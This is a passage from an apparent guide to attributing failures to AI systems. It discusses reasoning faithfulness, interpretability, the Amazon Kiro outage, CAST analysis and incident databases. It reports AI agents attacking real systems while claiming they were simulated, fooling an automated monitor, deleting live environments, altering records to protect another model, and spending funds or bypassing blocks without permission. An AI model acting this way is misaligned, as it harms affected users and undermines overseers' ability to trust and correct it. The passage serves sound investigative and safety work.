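| Remove a suspicious sentence from an email | 0 of 200 |
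| Remove an unrelated sentence of the same length | 13 of 200 |

The suspicious sentence looks like an important cause, because the action disappears without it. The unrelated sentence serves as a control, since almost any change to the input can affect a language model. When Anthropic replayed the model that had stopped its attack, the model stopped in 14 percent of runs with a neutral statement inserted into its reasoning, compared with 5.5 percent without one. The clearer instruction may have helped too, but a gap at least as large as the one between 12 and 5 would arise by chance about one time in seven, so investigators would need more runs to tell.

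Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Their AI agents looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edited the prompts, and measured the effect of each edit over 30 responses. In one case, the agents attributed a coding mistake to misleading names in the prompt and tested that explanation by renaming the items. However, a rare action may not appear in 30 responses.

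### What the model wrote about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is often the easiest evidence to read, but it may leave out what influenced the model. Developers train many such models by rewarding correct final answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that this does not ensure that the written steps validly lead to the answer.

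In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

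*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and more explicit hints. Individual models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its earlier result. The clearer hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement or an unannounced update to the model may explain the increase. The overall rate was 69.7 percent under one method of judging the answers and 82.6 percent under another. An investigator therefore can't use a published score as a measure of how reliable a model's reasoning was in a particular incident.

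A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. If the same holds for agents, investigators who get only an agent's report of its work will miss many of the influences recorded in its reasoning.

Asking the model for an explanation afterwards is even less reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) inserted false thoughts into the reasoning of three models. One thought was that the model should leave Albert Einstein off a list of great scientists because it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the models included the expected item more than 99 percent of the time without the hostile thoughts, but only 8 to 26 percent of the time with them, depending on the model. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the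 inserted reason in only 1 to 18 percent of cases. They usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to cover more fields of science.

The experiment also shows that written reasoning can affect what a model does, so the original text is worth preserving. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. But it cites other work showing that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a readable step may not have affected the answer.

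*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone using such text as evidence test whether it reflects the model's decision process. In the breaker example, investigators could delete the agent's remark that the line was overheating, replay the rest, and see whether the agent still opens the breaker. The remark could be wrong even if it influenced the agent, so investigators also need to check the line's temperature.

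Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation that relied on its models' written reasoning. In July 2026 it said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had shown fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence that the original had seen during its incident. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly done so for about 1 percent during the incident.

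The model's answers to later questions also depended on how the researchers asked them. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of replies, but this rose to 27 percent when it was told that its operators would not read the answer. The model's reasoning could mislead software as well as people. When tested on the transcript afterwards, one of Anthropic's automated monitors accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated and failed to flag the attack.

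### Looking inside the model

Investigators can use interpretability tools to look for an explanation of a model's behaviour in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One such tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. The description could reveal something that the model's own text leaves out, but it can also contain made-up details. Investigators need access to the model's internals to use the tool, so for a closed model they have to rely on the developer.

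Anthropic applied the tool to the Mythos 5 transcript. The model had referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. This is consistent with the model having doubts that it did not write down, but Anthropic considered its interpretability results only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. In some of the model's answers to later questions, the tool also detected signs that the model was making excuses to continue, but the tool may simply have been describing the argument in the text.

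Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for reading a model's activations help to identify the causes of its behaviour. They asked AI agents to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some agents could use one of three tools, while others had only the transcript. The agents with tools predicted no better than those without. The behaviours were mostly simple, so the tools might help more with complicated ones, but the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as "suggestive evidence".

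OpenAI notes that the internal features whose activations differ most between a misbehaving model and a similar well-behaved one may not cause the misbehaviour. It uses a calculation called attribution to find features more likely to have affected the output, but this calculation is approximate.

*Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (Bleeding Edge AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to catch a model cheating on a test and to diagnose a fault in the language of a model's output. A diagnosis of the language fault is easier to confirm than a claim about a hidden belief, because engineers can make the repair and see whether the problem disappears. So far, interpretability has been most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators can test by changing the inputs.

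### Model error or an unintended goal

Model error and the pursuit of an unintended goal are often the hardest explanations to separate, because the same harmful action can fit both. An agent that opens the wrong breaker by mistake should stop once somebody corrects it. If the agent looks for another way to cut off the same line, or hides what it did, an unintended goal becomes more likely. Anthropic's case studies from the summer of 2026 include models that disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. The warning signs included altered records and hidden code changes.

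The Anthropic investigation found something between the two. When researchers added signs that Mythos 5 was dealing with a real system, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent at one important point, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. A simple mistake about its surroundings would not explain that result. However, when the researchers stated unambiguously that the system was real, Mythos 5 always abandoned its planned route. In 22 percent of those runs, it looked for a simulated alternative.

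Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its assigned task recklessly. It found no sign of a goal beyond that task. Anthropic was judging its own model, so outside confirmation would be valuable. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared during training without becoming more common, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Adding more exercises meant to teach good conduct reduced it, but that does not show what caused it. Retraining the model without suspect data, as METR has proposed for the deepest inquiries, would be a more direct test.

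## Separating the AI's part from that of people and organisations

An AI agent can delete a live system only if somebody has given it access to that system. After a failure, one investigator could write that the agent deleted the system and another that a person gave it too much access, and both would be right. Companies usually have a reason to prefer one explanation, so investigators need a way to report both.

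### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Citing four unnamed people, it said engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. A senior employee told the newspaper there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

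Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. The engineer's account had "broader permissions than expected", and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The Decoder reports that Amazon acknowledged AI tools were involved but called this "a coincidence".

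If the newspaper and Amazon are both right about the facts, the outage had at least two but-for causes. The table assumes that the permissions Amazon intended would have blocked the deletion.

| | Permissions as they were | Permissions as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro tries to delete the environment | Outage | No outage |
| Kiro makes a smaller repair | No outage | No outage |

An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but investigators also need to know how likely an engineer would have been to do so. Suppose Kiro chooses deletion in 30 of 100 replays, while only 1 of 50 engineers given the same task proposes it. Using Kiro would then have raised the risk of deletion from about 2 percent to 30 percent. If the engineers proposed deletion as often as Kiro did, "coincidence" would be a fair description of Kiro's involvement.

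Amazon offers Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to blame something other than Kiro. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how much those sources saw. An investigator who could confirm both accounts should write that Kiro deleted the environment and that the engineer's permissions allowed the deletion, then assess each cause separately.

### The retail outages of March 2026

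Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

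Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code was not the root cause. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's explanation that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki.

The AI's part is harder to separate in this case than in the Kiro outage, because a person made the change. Somebody had left an outdated page on the wiki, the agent passed on its contents, the engineer trusted the answer, and no later check stopped the change. "Human error" and "bad advice from an AI system" each describe part of that sequence.

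The briefing note and Amazon's reply may not conflict. The note covered several months, while Amazon may have been counting only the incidents under review that week. The two may also have used different definitions of AI involvement. An investigator would need records to test each claim.

| Claim | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Kiro deleted the environment | The agent's instructions and commands, matched with the cloud platform's own log of the deletion |
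| The engineer had broader permissions than intended | The permissions on that day, their history, and a document showing what they should have been |
| It could have happened with any tool | Past changes that people made with the same permissions, and replays of Kiro on the same task |
| No second event affected AWS | The full list of AWS incidents for those months |
| Only one retail incident involved AI tools | Provenance records for every change behind the incidents, including engineers' questions to AI assistants |
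| The engineer followed inaccurate advice | The agent's answer, the version of the wiki page it used, and the engineer's change |

The list of incidents matters because Amazon's statements about a reported second AWS outage differed. Amazon first said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that an incident had occurred. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event occurred in an internal system outside AWS.

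AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. An official inquiry should ask for both the report and the logs behind it, because Amazon's staff chose what to include in the report.

### How a systemic analysis works

Investigators who want to examine a whole organisation can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. STAMP is her broader theory of accidents, which treats safety as a matter of control. People, organisations and machines each control something below them, and an accident happens when those controls are inadequate. Slightly condensed, the steps in her book *Engineering a Safer World* are:

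1. Identify the hazard and the safety constraint, meaning the rule that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what was supposed to enforce the constraint, what instructions they could give and what feedback they received.
3. List the events that led directly to the loss.
4. Examine the physical system and find out why its safeguards did not work.
5. Move up one level at a time. For each controller, record its duties, what it did, what it knew or wrongly believed, and the pressures on it.
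6. Look for poor communication between controllers, and for safeguards that weakened over time.
7. Recommend changes.

Leveson tells analysts to assume that most people meant well and to ask why their actions made sense at the time. She warns that phrases such as "should have" usually come from hindsight bias, because the analyst already knows the outcome.

An analysis of a 2006 plane crash in Lexington, Kentucky, shows how the method can help explain a human error. A Comair crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for their aircraft. The NTSB gave the crew's failure to check their position as the probable cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, that also explains why the crew thought they were in the right place. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their chart did not show the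 new one. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, which left it out of the flight papers. A single tired controller was handling both tower and radar, although FAA managers had given verbal guidance that two people should share the work.

Nelson's analysis records that the pilots broke a rule against conversation unrelated to the flight and did not compare the runway's heading with their compass. But an airline that only disciplined or retrained pilots would have left the next crew with the same charts and notices.

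### Applying CAST to the Kiro outage

The hazard in the Kiro case was a change that destroys a service in use. A suitable constraint would stop any person or program from deleting a live environment without an independent check. The middle column below is based on Amazon's statement and the newspaper's sources. The last column lists only possibilities that an investigator would have to test.

| Controller | Inadequate control | Why it may have happened |
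|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Deleted a live environment | Nothing in its task or tools indicated that customers were using it |
| Engineer | Let Kiro work without intervening | Kiro had handled similar tasks well, and the engineer thought the account could not delete a live system |
| Staff who managed access | Left the permissions too broad | The engineer had needed them for an earlier project |
| AWS management | Let Kiro use an operator's permissions without requiring a second person's approval | Managers had set the rules when only people made such changes |

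Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. So either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had changed the default. If the engineer approved it, investigators should find out what the request contained and whether it made clear that a live service would disappear. If somebody had switched the requests off, investigators should ask who was allowed to do that and why.

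Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which addresses the last row. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* notes that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access for agents. If a second AI agent can be the peer, both agents might make the same mistake.

### Nine factors in the Lion Air crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules, so it was not an AI system, but the investigators faced the same problem of separating the automation from the people around it. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes the Indonesian report's nine contributing factors, which in short were:

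1. Boeing followed industry guidelines in its assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions, but the assumptions were wrong.
2. Those assumptions and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit made it seem acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor.
3. With only one sensor, a single false reading could activate MCAS.
4. Manuals and training did not tell pilots about MCAS.
5. Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors.
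6. A repair company had miscalibrated the sensor.
7. Investigators could not establish that technicians had tested it properly after installing it.
8. The maintenance log left out important details of the previous flight's trouble.
9. The crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio traffic.

The previous flight is good evidence that MCAS and the bad sensor were not enough to cause a crash, because another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after switching off the automatic adjustment. It is also strong evidence against Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem. The captain began pulling the nose back up within about three seconds, but the crew did not yet understand what was pushing it down and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

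Nurcahyo Utomo, one of the investigators, said that the crash would not have happened if any of the nine factors had been absent. That is a stronger claim than the Indonesian report makes, because the report also counts factors that only made the accident more likely or more severe. Utomo's claim is hard to defend for the seventh factor, since nobody knows whether the technicians did the test properly. Investigators of an AI system should make the same distinction, and call something a but-for cause only if they have tested whether the failure would have happened without it.

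Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed less than five months later. Ethiopia's final report gave the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false sensor reading. The NTSB and France's BEA agreed that MCAS played a major role but objected that the report neglected the crew's actions, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The NTSB also said that a bird had probably broken the sensor and that Ethiopia had left out the NTSB's evidence for this. The NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft, but the BEA had less reason to protect Boeing because France is home to Boeing's rival Airbus.

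### Knight Capital's "rogue algorithm"

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its computers flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes. A newly installed program had worked correctly, but The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) blamed "an algorithm run amok" in it, and Davidson wrote of a "rogue algorithm" in the trade magazine Risk.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying them. A technician had copied the new program to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused Power Peg's setting to switch on the new program, so orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in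 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff also appear to have suspected the new program. They removed it from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. This was evidence against their explanation, because removing a faulty program should have reduced bad orders.

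A similar mistake could make an AI agent look rogue. If a company updates the agent's instructions on seven servers and misses the eighth, the agent may behave strangely on that server alone. Investigators should therefore compare the servers before they blame the model. If the same model receives the same inputs on all eight and misbehaves on one, the installation on that server is more likely to be at fault than the model.

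Knight had several chances to prevent the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no written rule requiring a second technician to check an installation, and no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The regulator, which fined Knight $12 million, concentrated on such controls because it was enforcing a rule about them, but the sequence of events supports its conclusion.

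### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. In a 2019 article, she called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light on the control panel led the operators to think a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close.

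The user in Amazon's phrase "user error" was an Amazon engineer, working with Amazon's tool and with permissions that somebody at Amazon had set. Unless the engineer also set those permissions, calling it "user error" blames one employee for an organisation's mistake.

The person closest to the failure may still deserve some of the blame, as the Uber operator did for streaming a television show. Investigators can ask whether that person had the information, time and authority to prevent the failure. An engineer who has to approve 200 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so their approval of a change is weak evidence that they checked it properly.

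Managers can also use an AI system as an excuse. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Blaming the AI can likewise hide a decision to give an agent too much access or, as with the rushed patches of November 2026, to cut testing short.

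### When everyone contributed

One objection to systemic analysis is that it divides the cause among so many parties that none of them has to act. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash contains 89 findings (Bellamy, 2019), and each party could point to the many that concern somebody else.

CAST partly answers the objection because it requires investigators to identify who was responsible for each safety constraint. They find either that nobody had that duty or that a particular person or organisation did not carry it out, so somebody has a specific problem to fix. The Lion Air findings did not prevent action. On the day Indonesia published them, the FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had repaired the sensor.

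The method does not rank causes by how much they contributed, so it is less useful for deciding which change to make first. Investigators can add counterfactual tests to rank them. In the Kiro case, suppose narrower permissions would have blocked all 30 deletions in the replays, while a clearer instruction would have prevented only 12. Amazon should then correct the permissions first, even if the instruction was also poor.

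Sometimes nobody had the duty. If no one at AWS was responsible for deciding which of an engineer's permissions an agent may use, blaming the engineer would leave that job unassigned. The investigators should recommend who takes it on and by what date.

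## Using databases of past AI incidents

Investigators who suspect an AI system can search for similar failures in the lists of AI incidents that several organisations keep. A search takes minutes, whereas replays or a simulation can take weeks. An earlier incident can suggest an explanation to test, but it can't establish the cause of a new failure. Many entries also rest on a few news articles, which is probably less evidence than the investigators already have.

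### Searching for precedents

Suppose a server at a water company has lost its files, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had access to it. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page lists a July 2026 case in which the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running the same model had accidentally deleted most of the files in his home directory. The agent was working in a high-autonomy mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Investigators should check whether the water company used that mode, and replay the task with and without it. The entry makes deletion by the agent more plausible, but an intruder or a technician could also have deleted the files.

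Investigators should also search by what the agent did and what permissions it had, because a model's name is a poor guide to how it will fail. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test in which a model from the same family found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it without permission. These cases have little in common with Shumer's lost files. For the water company, the closest precedent might be an incident in which another company's agent, Amazon's Kiro, deleted a live system.

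### How the main collections work

The 2024 figures below come from Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*.

| Collection | How entries get in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors review public submissions | 759 incidents in September 2024; entry numbers had reached 1671 by July 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Editors collect incidents and controversies | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
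| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Language models classify news stories | About 10 or 30 new entries a day (its own description gives both figures) |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations submit anonymised accounts | Not public |
| METR's list | Staff select from tests and developers' documents | 44 incidents in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI's misalignment reports | OpenAI chooses and writes them | 19 incidents by mid-October 2026 |

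Editors at the AI Incident Database group all reports about one event into a single incident. The database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports for the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Only Anthropic had the evidence for that campaign, so the 34 reports amount to little more than one source.

AIAAIC covers a wider range of events, including smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application produced the smog. An investigator studying how data centres strain a local grid might still find such an entry useful, but would have to leave it out of any count of failures caused by an AI system's actions.

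The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has relied on language models since November 2024. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it processes news reports. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a small model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary from three articles by leading outlets.

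A majority of articles is weak evidence if most of them repeat the same news agency story. Timing is a bigger problem for investigators, because the monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and later ones are likely to become a separate entry. It writes the summary when it adds the entry, usually long before any inquiry has finished. An official report clearing an AI system might therefore never be attached to the entry that named it.

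MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched its scheme for sharing AI incidents in October 2024. Organisations that submit incidents can be considered for membership, and members can see the shared data. A bank may be more willing to describe a failure there than in public, but an outside investigator would have to ask MITRE or a member for any relevant data.

The lists from METR and OpenAI contain more about what agents did and why. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. A news report could hardly have included that reasoning unless OpenAI had released it.

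### The OECD's label on the Amazon outages

The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* classifies the disputed outages at Amazon Web Services as an AI incident. Its automated explanation is that the "AI system's malfunction" directly caused operational harm. The entry records that Amazon blamed user error, but calls the tool's autonomous actions "central to the events".

Calling the outage an AI incident is easier to defend than the explanation. The OECD's definition doesn't require a malfunction, only that the use of an AI system leads, even indirectly, to certain harms, including disruption of critical infrastructure. Kiro's use led to the outage even in Amazon's version, in which an engineer's permissions were too broad. But the outage affected a tool for tracking cloud spending, which may not count as critical infrastructure.

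Nobody outside Amazon has established that Kiro malfunctioned. The summary also describes the changes as unauthorised, although the engineer may have approved them. Another field gives the AI system's task as "content generation", which is a poor description of deleting a live environment. The OECD warns that it does not verify the information in the monitor, so investigators should use an entry to find the articles.

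Some entries do not involve an action by an AI system. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes a company reorganisation, which is included because losing the team could plausibly make future incidents more likely. The entry may interest policymakers, but investigators would be wrong to count it as a precedent.

### Entries with an unknown cause

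*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition of an incident, which covers "alleged" harms and near harms where an AI system is "implicated", so an entry records an allegation. The editors treat causation as a question of whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and they accept that this may be impossible to answer. Public sources seldom include a model's configuration, even the developer may not know how a customer had modified the system, and someone may have destroyed the logs.

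One response is to mark how certain each statement is. A scheme for classifying technical failures, hosted by the AI Incident Database, separates known causes from possible ones. By 2024, analysts had applied it to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents. The database's *Scalable AI incident classification* has since described an automated alternative that gives each incident severity scores and a confidence rating. The confidence rating is based on whether the reports contain enough information to classify the incident, so a detailed newspaper story could get a high rating and still be wrong about the cause.

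Counting incidents is also difficult because it is often unclear what counts as one incident. A single entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while other Tesla crashes have their own entries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, Paeth and colleagues could not say when the incident began or ended. They also ask whether the harm to each family should count separately.

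*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes a category called "variants" for repeats of a known incident that share its causes, AI system and kind of harm. Database editors have limited time, so they can study some incidents in depth or record every similar one, but not both. Investigators who want to know how often a tool has failed should therefore read the entries and count the separate failures themselves.

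### Fifty incidents and no denominator

Incident counts can show which of two AI tools is more dangerous only if we also know how much people use each tool and what share of its failures reach the database. If a database contains 50 incidents involving one coding agent and five involving another, the first may be used more, or a larger share of its failures may be reported.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
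|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 5 |
| Tasks completed | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 5 | 50 |
| Share of incidents that reach the database | 50% | 5% |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 10 | 1,000 |

Tool B actually fails 100 times as often per task. No public AI incident database contains the second or fourth row, because nobody reports the tasks an agent completes without trouble. Developers and deployers could count completed tasks from their own records. The share of incidents that go unreported is much harder to estimate.

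The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. If the use of AI grew tenfold over those years, the risk per use could have fallen. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can fall while the number of incidents rises. For example, if outages make up 10 of 100 stories one month and 15 of 300 the next, their share halves even though there are more stories about outages.

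A database of AI incidents also leaves out failures that had nothing to do with AI. An investigator who wants to know what share of telecoms outages AI systems cause needs a count of all telecoms outages. If there were 2,000 in a year and AI systems caused 50, the share would be 2.5 percent, but an AI incident database would include at most the 50. It therefore cannot provide the base rate that investigators need before they trust a test for AI agents.

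### Whose failures get recorded

Reporters are more likely to cover events that are large, strange or close to them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and with the politics of the outlet. Newspapers may never report a trading firm's twenty-minute failure, and a database built from news will then omit it.

Lists based on developers' disclosures can make the most open company look the worst. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 24 of the 44 cases come from public documents, and 21 of those come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff chose the most interesting examples from a much larger number of cheating attempts. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

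In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. Because of how the cases were selected, it doesn't follow that 57 percent of misbehaving agents are deceptive.

Disclosures can also arrive too late. OpenAI published its first six reports on 16 September 2026, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and added four cases in October. All four had happened in June, and Forlini notes that the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. An investigator searching for precedents in July would have found none of the four, so an empty search result is weak evidence that a model has behaved well.

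### How aviation collects reports

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that better sharing of reports might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

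Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report such events to NASA, which runs the reporting system for the FAA and removes names from the reports. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, people have less to fear from reporting their mistakes to it. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

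Aviation authorities make reporting mandatory for the more serious events. US airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain dangerous incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. EU rules require pilots, engineers and controllers to report a long list of occurrences within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Their organisations must then analyse the events that pose a safety risk and send the results to the authorities, who store them in a common format.

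Even in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA warns, the number of voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is. Aviation can still calculate accident rates because reporting accidents is compulsory and airlines record how many flights they make.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory and voluntary reporting. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting and adding a channel for the public. A public channel could have helped in cases such as Shumer's, where a customer was the first to notice the failure.

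Aviation's voluntary reporting system would only partly work for AI, because an AI agent can get past an access control with no person watching, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows about it soon afterwards. Airlines have a milder version of this problem and routinely scan flight data for unusual events. AI developers would need to scan their agents' logs in the same way. OpenAI says it has extended such monitoring to all its training and evaluation runs of this kind.

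### Fields that would support attribution

Agarwal and Nene compared the fields in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found that neither recorded the AI system's version, the incident's severity or its cause. An investigator could learn from an entry that a product had failed, but not whether the version that failed was the same as the one under investigation. Agarwal and Nene proposed a format for recording AI incidents in telecoms and other digital infrastructure, with 30 fields that include all three.

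However, their only options for the cause are AI misconfiguration, a predictive maintenance error, a security vulnerability and human-related AI errors. An investigator who found that an AI system was running but made no difference to the failure would have no suitable option. A better field would let the investigator classify the system's action as a but-for cause, a contributing cause, not a cause, or undetermined, and give the evidence for that choice.

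*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, proposes a template for incident reports that covers the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. These categories would help determine whether an AI system caused a failure if the technical data included the system's exact version and the circumstances included its permissions. An early guess about the cause could remain in the database for years unless it is later corrected, for instance by the independent investigators that CSET also recommends.

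The table below shows how a more useful entry on Amazon's December outage might look.

| Field | Entry, with its source |
|---|---|
| Action by the AI system | Deleted and rebuilt an environment (unnamed people, through a newspaper) |
| Role in the failure | Disputed; no published counterfactual test |
| Model version and settings | Not public |
| Permissions | Broader than expected (Amazon) |
| Dates | Outage in December 2025, first reported in February 2026 |
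| Similar tasks completed safely | Not public |

Much of this entry is blank or disputed, which helps an investigator see which records to request from Amazon and makes readers unlikely to mistake the entry for a finding. For sensitive details, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates what should go in the incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. A database could then record that a transcript exists without publishing it.

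Governments and standards bodies have begun to adopt common formats. In April 2026 the Government of India (2026) issued a standard for AI incident databases in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes an earlier draft that emphasised learning over penalties. India is also promoting the approach abroad, and in June it submitted a revised draft for cable networks to the ITU (2026), the UN telecoms agency. TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way* reports that in August a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a shared format for incidents involving AI agents.

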